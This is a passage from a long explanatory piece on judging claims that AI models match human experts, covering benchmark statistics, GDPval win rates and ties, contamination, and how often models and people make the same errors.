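so extra runs shrink only the part that comes from the runs. That can still help a lot. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case with 198 questions and plausible assumed variances, in which going from 1 run to 10 lowers the smallest difference that two models' scores would reliably reveal from 13.2 points to 7.5.

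Some developers publish error bars based only on repeated runs. As Wang explains, these leave out the variation between questions. They indicate how the model would do if it were given the same questions again. That is enough for a driving theory test whose questions are public, but a claim that a model matches experts in medicine or law also covers questions that aren't in the test.

Experts can't take the same test ten times, because they remember their answers. They also differ, so the human score depends on which experts took part. Suppose that experts' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and that five experts take the test. The choice of experts alone then gives their average a standard error of 10 / √5, or about 4.5 points, and more questions don't reduce it. Even with unlimited questions and an observed difference of zero, showing equality within 5 points would take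 at least eleven experts.

The same thing happens when a few judges grade the answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined four benchmarks graded by language models. On three, two judges with 30 questions gave more reliable scores than one judge could with any number of questions. This is why McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM reporting standard has developers report the number of people in a human baseline and a measure of uncertainty for their score. Under the standard, developers should also explain any use of different summaries for the human and model scores, such as a best score for one and an average for the other.

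### Ties that come from the test

Even a statistically sound tie may come from the way the test works. The simplest case is a ceiling effect, where the test is so easy for both sides that both score close to 100% however much they differ on harder questions. Five of Ku's eight models scored between 96% and 100% on the official 77 questions, and Kimi K2 Thinking answered all of them correctly.

At a score of 100%, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though some uncertainty remains. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual intervals are generally too narrow on small tests, and recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For 77 right answers out of 77, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 95% to 100%, which includes Kimi's score of 97.2% on the 1,037 questions.

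Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that 29 of 60 benchmarks were saturated, meaning that the top models' scores were too close to tell apart and near the highest that anyone seems able to reach. GPQA Diamond has also become saturated. The testing company Vals AI no longer runs it on new models, and the top three scores in its *GPQA Diamond* results of September 2026 were 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, a gap of about one and a half questions between first and third place.

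A margin that is reasonable in the middle of the scale can be far too wide near the top. If two sides both score 95% on 198 questions, the 90% interval for the difference between their scores is ±3.6 points, so they count as equivalent under a 5-point margin. But a score of 94% means six times as many mistakes as a score of 99%. Near the top, it is better to set the margin on error rates.

Wrong answer keys can lower the highest score that correct answers can earn. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) rechecked fifteen older benchmarks and found errors in about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school math problems. On most of the fifteen, faulty questions or answers accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures, though some of the rest were real. Harder tests have errors too. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a June 2026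 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems in that benchmark of research-level mathematics.

Errors in the answer key can also make unequal test takers look equal. If 10% of a test's official answers are wrong, an expert who answers every question correctly scores 90%. A model that gets nine in ten of the questions with correct official answers right scores 81%. But if its training data included the answer key (called contamination) and it repeats the wrong official answers too, it scores 91%.

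Extra attempts have a similar effect. A model that solves 45% of tasks on a single attempt would, with two independent attempts at each task, tie with experts who scored 70% with one. The paper may mention the second attempt only in the small print.

### How to word the result

Readers can rarely check any of this, because few researchers publish the statistics. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, while 32.4% included a human baseline. So at least half of the benchmarks with a human baseline used neither estimates nor tests. The review doesn't cover benchmarks that companies released without peer review, or anything from the past two years.

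Studies in which people rate AI-written text look no better. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found that 9% of such papers reported statistical metrics and that none calculated in advance how large a sample they needed.

The wording of a parity claim should depend on where the 90% interval lies. With a margin of 5 points, the possibilities include these:

| 90% interval for the model's score minus the experts' | What the testers can say |
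|---|---|
| −7.6 to +7.6 | We detected no difference, but either side could be ahead by more than 5 points. |
| −3 to +3 | The scores are equivalent within 5 points. |
| +1 to +4 | The model scored higher, but by less than 5 points. |
| −2 to +9 | The model is not worse than the experts by more than 5 points. |

Large tests commonly show a model ahead by less than the margin, which may look contradictory because a difference is detected but the scores still count as equal. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, detected a difference between the two languages for four models, but no gap exceeded 4.8 points, well within the 10-point margin.

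The model and the experts both scored 70%. To announce this honestly, the developer would give both scores and the numbers of questions and experts, and would explain that the test detected no difference but could not rule out a gap of 7 points in either direction. The developer would have to test the model on many more questions before claiming that it "matches experts".

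## What a win rate against professionals measures

Legal briefs, sales presentations and translations have no single right answer, so testers can ask a professional to compare the model's version with a human one and pick the better. OpenAI's GDPval works this way, and the company's claim that GPT-5.2 matched or surpassed human experts is based on its results. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the model won, or that it won or tied, depending on how OpenAI counted ties. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that the model did half of the work correctly.

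### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. It includes up to five occupations per sector, those with the highest total pay among occupations whose work is at least 60% digital. Workers in these occupations, who include software developers, lawyers, registered nurses and hotel concierges, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

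People from these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 per occupation. They needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average. Each task has a request, often reference files, and a finished piece of work, called the deliverable. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and some screenshots into a branded PDF manual for club reservations. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the paper's results come from those.

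Other professionals from the same occupation then ranked the human deliverable against the model's, without labels. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model did every task three times and three people graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Style could still reveal which deliverable was the model's, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

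According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the human baseline for each task is a single deliverable made by the person who wrote the task. That probably helps the human side, since the person who wrote a request knows best what it means.

Graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. Two graders got full credit for the same verdict and half credit if only one of them called a tie. Without ties, two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so 71% leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Suppose that every comparison has a correct verdict, and that each grader independently finds it with probability q. Then

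q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

which gives q ≈ 0.82. If the model's work were truly better on 30% of tasks, graders like these would prefer it 0.3 × 0.82 + 0.7 × 0.18 ≈ 37% of the time. If it were truly better on 90%, they would prefer it only about 76% of the time. Grading errors therefore pull the result toward 50% from either side, which makes a weak model look closer to the experts and a strong one look less far ahead. Real graders also differ in taste, so this is only a rough guide.

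### Wins, ties and the 50% line

Let W, T and L be the shares of comparisons that the model wins, ties and loses. The win rate is W, and the win-or-tie rate is W + T. If the model and the experts are equally good, the model should win as often as it loses, so W = L. Since the three shares add up to 1, two equal sides would produce

win rate = (1 − T) / 2

win-or-tie rate = (1 + T) / 2

If a model performs as well as the professionals, its win rate and win-or-tie rate are both 50% only when there are no ties. If graders call a tie in 20% of comparisons, an equally good model has a win rate of 40% and a win-or-tie rate of 60%. At that tie rate, a model with a win-or-tie rate of 50% has won 30% of the comparisons and lost 50%, so it is clearly behind. A model with a win rate of 50% has lost only 30%, so it is clearly ahead.

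In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of seven models. It won or tied 47.6% of the time and lost the other 52.4%, so it lost to the experts more often than it beat them, however many of the 47.6% were ties. But Patwardhan and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that models had equaled or beaten the experts in "just over half the tasks". In the version for the 2026 ICLR conference, they corrected this to "just under half", the wording OpenAI had used in its announcement.

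The slip made little difference to the evidence, because the test couldn't measure the win rate that finely. The standard error would be 1.1 percentage points if all 1,980 comparisons were independent, and 3.4 points if the nine comparisons on each task always came out the same way. The actual standard error is somewhere between these figures.

*Introducing GPT‑5.2* (OpenAI, December 2025) gives separate figures for wins, so readers can work out the ties by subtraction. Thinking and Pro are two versions of the model, and Pro takes longer to answer.

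| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win-or-tie rate | Win-or-tie rate if the sides were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 38.8% | about 52% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 70.9% | about 61% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 74.1% | about 57% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking won just under 50% of its comparisons with experts, but it won more often than it lost, taking 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties. It won or tied about 71% of all comparisons. With this many ties, a model evenly matched with the experts would win or tie about 61%, so GPT-5.2 Thinking's lead on this measure is about 10 points, rather than the 21 points you get by comparing its rate with 50%.

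OpenAI sets parity with professionals at 50%, counting wins and ties together. Its 2026 conference poster for *GDPval* has a "50% parity line", and a chart reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use* marks the human baseline at the same place. Counting ties hardly mattered for GPT-5, which rarely tied, but it gives GPT-5.2 Thinking an advantage of about ten points.

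### The 2026 scores

The newest win-or-tie rates are 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, which OpenAI published in April in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). A month earlier, *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4. Neither announcement specifies who did the grading. The latest scores that OpenAI explicitly attributes to human judges are those for GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

It matters whether a win rate comes from human graders or from OpenAI's automated grader, which is built on GPT-5. The automated grader agreed with human graders 66% of the time, not much less often than human graders agreed with each other, but it did worse on work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models tend to favor their own answers, and they don't consider the automated grader a full substitute for experts.

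If experts did grade GPT-5.5, its lead is hard to dismiss. It lost 15.1% of its comparisons, so it could be behind the professionals only if about 70% were ties, more than three times the share for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* is sometimes confused with GDPval because of its name. It uses GDPval's 220 public tasks, but runs the models in its own software and turns blind comparisons into Elo ratings. In Elo, a system from chess, the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), released in July, has GDPval-AA ratings but no win-or-tie rate. GPT-5.6 Sol has 1,747.8 and GPT-5.5 has 1,493.7, so the usual Elo formula predicts that Sol will beat GPT-5.5 about 81% of the time. The table has no rating for professionals, so Sol's 1,747.8 can't support a claim of parity with them and doesn't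 belong on the same graph as the 84.9%.

### What the graders rewarded

Graders can prefer one deliverable over another for many reasons. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' written reasons, factual errors came up in about 2% to 3% of the samples from each of four models. Missing content and broken formatting were more common complaints. But these counts include only errors that graders noticed and wrote down, and a wrong figure in a spreadsheet is easier to miss than a missing slide.

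Better instructions raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 points. More than half of its PDFs had contained stray black squares, so the team wrote a general prompt that told the model to convert its files to images, look at them, and check its work before submitting. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Clients care about formatting, so the deliverables did improve, but the 5 points don't reflect an increase in legal or financial knowledge.

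### Bad losses, short prompts and long tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues had additional experts rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, to separate narrow losses from serious failures. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong if used, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. About another 26% were "bad", meaning unfit for use. Nearly half were "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% the new expert thought the model's version was better.

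GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so the catastrophic ratings correspond to just under 2% of all its deliverables, and the bad and catastrophic ratings together to about 18%. Both shares could be too low, because nobody rated the deliverables that won or tied, and a well-presented report can contain a dangerous mistake that the original grader missed.

Nobody rated the human deliverables either. GPT-5 beat the professionals in more than a third of comparisons, and some of the losing human work may have been unfit for use, or worse. Without those ratings, we can't tell whether one catastrophe in 55 is more than a professional would cause. The study could have asked the same experts to rate the losing human work on the same scale.

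The team also tested how much GPT-5 depended on detailed instructions by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter prompts left out details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse with them and had particular trouble working out the context. The exact win rates aren't comparable with the main results because the team used an earlier version of the task set.

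Only GPT-5 redid the tasks with the short prompts, so this experiment had no human control group. Someone unfamiliar with the company might have struggled with those prompts too, but an employee usually knows things like which spreadsheet the boss means. However, the graders, who do these jobs themselves, rated 89% of the original tasks, which had the full prompts, as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as requests in real work.

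Win rates were also highest on tasks that take a professional up to two hours, and fell steadily as tasks got longer. The overall win rate therefore depends on the mix of long and short tasks, and a firm whose projects take weeks should expect a lower one.

How long the tasks take is uncertain. The people who wrote the 220 tasks reported the times, and other professionals checked them. The median was 5 hours. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median estimate of 2.34 hours of expert time for the same tasks.

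### From 90 times faster to 1.12 times

OpenAI announced in September 2025 that models could complete GDPval tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper" than experts. It added that this counted only the model's running time and fees, and left out the human work of checking and fixing the results. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what happens when that work is included. In their simplest case, a professional has the model do the task, reviews the result, and does the whole task again by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

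time with the model = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's running time, R is the review time, H is the time an expert needs to do the task, and w is the share of the model's work that is good enough. They put R at 109 minutes and H at 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the expert, so M was about 4.5 minutes, and w was 39%:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

An expert working alone needs 404 minutes, so using the model is 1.12 times as fast. It also lowers the cost by a factor of 1.18, though the model's fees alone were 474 times lower than the expert's pay. GPT-4o, with a w of 12.5%, would have made the expert slower, because reviewing its work took more time than its few successes saved.

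The result is sensitive to the assumptions. The table shows the speedup under some alternative assumptions, calculated with the same formula. Each row changes only what it describes.

| Assumption | Expert alone | With the model | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the paper, for GPT-5 | 404 min | 360 min | 1.12 |
| Somebody also reviews the expert's work for 109 minutes | 513 min | 426 min | 1.20 |
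| The expert redoes only "bad" and "catastrophic" work | 404 min | 185 min | 2.2 |
| Tasks take the expert half as long | 202 min | 237 min | 0.85 |
| Tasks take the expert 9.49 hours | 569 min | 461 min | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking's speed and win-or-tie rate | 404 min | 263 min | 1.5 |

Patwardhan and colleagues note that in most of these jobs somebody checks the professional's work too, and their calculation leaves that time out. It also leaves out the possibility that the professional's deliverable isn't good enough. They think their method penalizes the model too heavily when the professional asks it to try again, because people learn to write better prompts and to review faster. All of this makes the model look worse than it should. But they also left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which in some fields could wipe out the savings from many successful tasks.

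Treating every loss as a failure is probably the harshest assumption. A deliverable can lose to the work of someone with 14 years' experience and still be usable, and the severity ratings suggest this was common. If the professional redid only the work that deserved a "bad" or "catastrophic" rating, using GPT-5 would more than double their speed.

The task times matter just as much. The 9.49-hour row uses the average from the paper's summary of the 220 tasks, which doesn't match the 404 minutes in its cost model. If the true average were below about 4.9 hours and reviews still took 109 minutes, using GPT-5 would slow the professional down. The shorter estimates in *Joules-to-GDP* make this a real possibility, though a median can't simply replace an average.

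OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 Thinking worked at more than 11 times the speed of an expert, compared with 90 times for GPT-5. Yet GPT-5.2 Thinking gives the larger speedup once review is included, because having fewer deliverables to redo saves more time than the model's extra running time of about half an hour adds. But as long as someone spends 109 minutes checking each deliverable, even a perfect and instantaneous model would make the work only 3.7 times as fast.

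### "Approaching industry experts"

Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that the best models of 2025 were "approaching industry experts in deliverable quality". The equivalence rests on the preferences of professional graders, who liked the best model's version at least as much as the human one in 47.6% of comparisons. Those preferences are directly relevant to the quality of deliverables. The figure also supports "approaching", if the word means close but still behind, although the severity of mistakes is known only for one model and not for the people. The conclusion leaves out that the result might not carry over to short prompts or longer tasks, but this doesn't refute a claim about finished work on well-specified tasks. The claim is sound, and newer models have since surpassed the level it describes.

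The same evidence gives much weaker support for conclusions about jobs. GDPval leaves out manual work, proprietary software, tacit knowledge and communication with other people, and the model gets one attempt and cannot ask questions or respond to feedback. The 220 benchmark tasks involve 208 of the 1,470 tasks that the US Department of Labor's O*NET database lists for these occupations. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks that can be written down. In the conference version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues warned against "premature claims about job replacement" and said nobody should use the results to justify hiring or firing.

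Some of the coverage was less careful. The headline of Business Ghana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* extended the claim to "a wide range of jobs", although GPT-5 had lost about six in ten comparisons. In the article, OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, said more modestly that people could use the models to "offload some of their work". The newsletter Import AI described the models as "extremely close to plugging in as being the same as humans", which treats a result about deliverables as one about workers. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* had an accurate headline, but the article described the win rate as how often the AI "did better than an industry expert" and didn't mention ties.

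OpenAI's language also grew stronger as the scores rose. In December 2025 it called GPT-5.2 Thinking its first model to perform "at or above a human expert level". The human grading supports that for well-specified tasks. The Decoder later reported that GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals "across 44 occupations", but an average score can't show that it did so in each one. In the 2025 results, some occupations had low win rates for every model. With five public tasks per occupation, a score for lawyers or nurses alone could be off by 40 points or more in either direction.

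## How models and experts reach right and wrong answers

GDPval's graders saw only finished work, and most benchmarks count only right answers, so two test takers can earn the same score in different ways. One may understand the subject while the other has seen the questions before. Even if both understand it, they may get entirely different questions wrong. To conclude that a model has the experts' ability, we need to know how the model and the experts reached their answers and which questions each got wrong.

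### What a right answer is evidence of

People want a model that can do mathematics, and a mathematics benchmark is a way of finding out whether it can. Psychologists call an ability like this a construct, a quantity that we have to infer from tests because we can't measure it directly the way we measure height. A test has construct validity if its scores accurately reflect the construct.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, borrows two checks from psychology. The first, convergent validity, is that tests of the same ability should agree, so a model that does unusually well on one mathematics benchmark should also do well on another. The second, discriminant validity, is that these tests should agree with each other more than with tests of other abilities. If scores on mathematics benchmarks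 correlated as strongly with geography scores as with each other, they would be evidence of some general talent for benchmarks, not of mathematical ability in particular.

A model can answer questions correctly without the ability being tested if it uses surface cues, which are features that correlate with the right answer but don't make it right. For example, the correct options on a medical test may usually be the longest because test writers word them more carefully. A model that always picks the longest option would then score well without knowing any medicine.

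The other common problem is contamination. The experts see the questions for the first time, while the model may have read them in its training data, with the answers, on dozens of websites. If a model recalls the answers to a share c of the questions and has an accuracy of a on the rest, then

score = c + (1 − c) × a

Suppose the experts and the model both score 80%, and the model correctly answers every question it has seen before. If it has seen 13.8% of the questions, its accuracy on the rest is about 77%, so the scores are only slightly misleading. If it has seen 72.5%, its accuracy on the rest is about 27%, barely better than guessing among four options. The same paper reports both contamination rates for the same questions.

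### Three searches for contamination

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) examined MMLU, a public multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and tested six models that are now dated, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B.

The first step was a web search for 513 of the questions, nine per subject. A question counted as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five results, along with the text of the correct answer. By this test, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated. The rate for philosophy was 66.7%, but that is six questions out of nine, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 35% to 88%.

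Finding a question online doesn't prove that a model trained on it, and a search engine misses much of what models train on. Reddy and Karmakar estimated that contamination had raised scores by about 4 points. They multiplied the reported accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, without comparing the models' accuracy on contaminated and clean questions, so their estimate is an assumption.

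The next experiment tested whether the models depended on familiar wording. GPT-4o rewrote 100 other MMLU questions from six subjects, once in different words and once with indirect references. For example, "Napoleon" might become "the emperor who died on Saint Helena". The six models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. In law and ethics, the indirect versions lowered accuracy by 19.8 points.

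The researchers attribute the large drops to contamination, and describe law and ethics as among the most contaminated subjects. But the law and ethics questions came from Professional Law and Moral Scenarios, and neither is on their list of the 15 most contaminated subjects. The last subjects on that list had two flagged questions out of nine, so Professional Law and Moral Scenarios had at most two flagged questions each. The paper's averages also don't match its results by subject, which put accuracy on the original questions at 66.0% instead of 61.5%, and the average drop at 11.5 points instead of 7.0.

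Scores may drop for reasons other than memorization. Indirect questions take an extra step to work out, and people would probably do worse on them too, but no people took the test. The rewritten questions may also contain mistakes. GPT-4o, which wrote them, was the only model that did no worse on them.

The last experiment tested whether models could fill in hidden parts of the 513 questions. In one task, the models were given the question and the correct answer and had to supply a missing wrong option. On average, they reproduced it word for word 14.2% of the time. In the other task, they had to restore the longest significant word in the question, and did so 47.4% of the time. A question counted as contaminated if a model restored that word or produced at least half the words of the hidden option. By this rule, 72.5% were contaminated.

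That rule is too generous, because language models learn by predicting missing text, and even a person who had never seen a question could often fill in a missing word from context. The exact wrong options are better evidence, because it's hard to see how a model could guess most of them. The experiment lacks a control group of new questions that no model could have seen, which would show how often the models succeed by guessing.

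Even real familiarity with a question doesn't guarantee a right answer. The rule flagged 72.9% of the questions for GPT-4o, but it got only 58.8% of the original questions right in the rewording experiment. DeepSeek-R1 got 29.2% right, close to guessing, and never restored a word or an option exactly. A fault in how its answers were read seems a more likely explanation than the special form of memorization that Reddy and Karmakar propose.

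The three experiments make it very likely that these models had seen some of MMLU, but they don't show how much this affected their scores. A more direct test would use new questions, written after the models' training and kept offline. The researchers suggest writing 100 to 200 per field and having people try them first to check that they are as difficult as the old ones. But 200 questions, about the size of GPQA Diamond, are too few to reveal small differences, so the test would catch only serious contamination.

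### Looking for abilities behind many scores

Flaws in single benchmarks matter less if we can combine many of them. Kearns tried this with 4,395 open models and 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, on subjects such as logic, sarcasm and sports. The average correlation between scores on two sets was 0.64, but it ranged from 0.11 between sports and a puzzle about liars to 0.93 between two sets that both involve recalling the attributes of listed objects.

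The standard tool for this is a latent factor model:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a model's scores, f is a short list of its underlying abilities, L specifies how much each test depends on each ability, and e is the part of each score specific to that test. When Kearns fitted the equation, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tests shared. Kearns suspected that this factor, which looks like general intelligence, mostly reflected model size, since larger models do better at nearly everything.

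The thesis therefore proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which each ability depends partly on the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The model relates abilities to scores with an S-shaped curve that starts at the guessing rate, instead of a straight line. Two factors of similar importance (41% and 36%) and a smaller one (14%) then replace the dominant factor.

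Kearns credits the thesis's treatment of size with removing the dominant factor, but the results suggest the curve removed it. A version with the curve and no size term gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The new factors still correlate with size. Kearns then left out each set of questions in turn and predicted how the best models would score on it. The average error was 1.156 with the new method and 1.473 with the leading alternative, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

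The method is promising but can't yet establish that a model has a particular ability. The thesis also has no data on people, so it can't show whether abilities that go together in experts also go together in models. Readers of a parity claim can still apply the idea behind convergent validity by checking whether the model also matches experts on a different, preferably newer, test of the same ability.

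### Measuring whether two test takers miss the same questions

Wrong answers contain information that the total score leaves out. Error consistency is how far two test takers fail on the same items, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. The usual measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A model and an expert agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If each gets 90 of 100 questions right and their errors are independent, both should be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. Each makes ten mistakes, and κ depends on how many of these fall on the same questions.

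| Questions that both get wrong | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 4 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 82% | 0 |
| 0 | 80% | −0.11 |

A hospital that has one reader per scan would get the same number of mistakes from either of them. If it has three readers who vote, error consistency matters a great deal. Three readers who are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors reach a correct majority with probability

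0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%

Three copies of one model that make identical errors stay at 90%, because they always vote the same way. Human readers fall in between, because they went to similar medical schools and find the same scans difficult. The table assumes that any two people share four of their ten mistakes, and that all three share two of those four.

| Panel of three, each 90% accurate | Accuracy of the majority |
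|---|---|
| Independent errors | 97.2% |
| Two people, and a model whose errors are independent of theirs | 94.8% |
| Three people | 92.0% |
| Three identical models | 90.0% |

Under these assumptions, replacing one of the three people with an equally accurate model improves the panel, but replacing all three makes it worse. Individual accuracy is the same in every row, so a claim of parity based on it doesn't show whether a replacement would improve the panel or make it worse.

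### From image recognition to language models

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced this way of comparing people and neural networks. It adapts a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between raters. The human data came from people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. Sixteen image recognition networks classified the same pictures.

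Some of the pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On these, the average κ between two people was 0.331, so human errors are far from independent. Between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, it was only 0.068. If the people and the network had all been 90% accurate, two people would have shared about four of every ten mistakes, and a person and the network between one and two. CORnet-S, a newer network modeled on the primate visual system, had a similarly low κ with people, 0.066, but its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711.

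The networks tested are long obsolete, and most of the pictures were deliberately strange. But on ordinary photographs, where people and networks were both about 96% accurate, the more accurate networks were less consistent with people. Only two people did that part of the experiment, so it deserves less weight than the rest.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that a weakness of κ for language models is that it ignores which wrong answers they choose. If two models miss the same ten questions but choose different wrong answers every time, κ is still 1. Their measure, CAPA, counts agreement only when models choose the same option. It also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so a model that is 51% sure of A and 49% sure of B counts as close to one with those numbers reversed.

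Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with similarly accurate models from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes became. This held on two multiple-choice benchmarks, so it may not apply to essays or code.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, with more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but accurate models made similar errors even when they shared neither.

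Random choice is a weak baseline, however. A good multiple-choice question has a wrong option that tempts people who half know the subject, and experts who answer incorrectly would probably choose it too. Neither study asked people the same questions, so the studies show that models resemble each other, but not that they do so more than experts would.

### Newer evidence on shared mistakes

Later studies have found the same pattern in newer models and other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best single model scored 90.5%, but comparing it with the vote isn't quite fair, since weaker models would pull the vote down even if their errors were independent.

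*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that all of them were wrong on 16 of 480 questions. If each model independently missed one question in five, all 15 would miss the same question about three times in a hundred billion. The study also found that models fail together much more often than the correlations between pairs suggest, so checking models two at a time understates the risk that all of them are wrong.

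Some shared "mistakes" may be errors in the answer key, since good models tend to agree on the right answer when the official one is wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this on questions asking for a rough numerical estimate. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong official answer, and removing them changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%. That seems to rule out the answer key as the main cause on those questions, though the models were small and other benchmarks may have more errors in their keys.

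Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily make their errors more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. The errors of frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as for two of Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07. A weaker model can therefore be a useful second opinion, although its own mistakes may outweigh the benefit of its independence.

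Forecasting is one of the few areas where the correlation between models' errors can be compared with a human figure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models predict the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The study cites earlier research that puts the typical range for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Those forecasters answered different questions, so the exact ratio is only a rough guide, but the gap is large.

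Shared errors matter most when many organizations rely on similar models. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The simulation didn't include human recruiters, but they also agree about who is a weak applicant, so their figure would be well above 0.3%.

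### Where human and machine errors look alike

Two studies from 2026 found considerable similarities between human and machine errors, despite the low κ between people and image networks. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) used the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid.

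The human answers came from more than 1,700 people online, of whom 1,387 remained after the researchers removed probable misclicks, blank grids and copies of the examples. The models were Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, which ran at three levels of reasoning effort. People solved an estimated 59.9% of the puzzles on their first attempt, Qwen solved 80.6%, and GPT-OSS solved between 25.0% and 72.3%, depending on effort.

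To find the rule behind a wrong answer, the researchers started with a program that solves the puzzle correctly. They had a language model propose small edits that would make the program produce that same wrong answer, then ran each edited program and kept only those that did. This method accounted for 49% of the human errors and, depending on the model, 51% to 63% of the models' errors.

People and models both tended to choose rules simpler than the correct one, or rules that fit only some of the examples. One puzzle requires the solver to color the least common shape red. The most frequent wrong answer was to color the rightmost shape, which works in the first two examples but not in the third. Picking the wrong feature in this way was the most common type of error for people and for every model.

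LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell human from machine errors by the operations that the edits had added or removed. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a random machine error as more machine-like than a random human error on the same puzzle. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The classifiers reached 0.65 to 0.69 for all models together, but only 0.57 to 0.63 for the two setups that were more accurate than people, which was not reliably better than guessing.

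The classifiers used only counts of basic operations, and one given more information might have done better. The test also covered only the 56 puzzles on which people and all four setups had made an error that the method could explain. About half of the human errors fitted no edited program and were left out, and these may be the errors least like a machine's.

People and models also tended to fail on different puzzles. The correlation between how often people and a model solved each puzzle was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models. So the models made the kinds of mistakes people make, but often on puzzles where people didn't make them.

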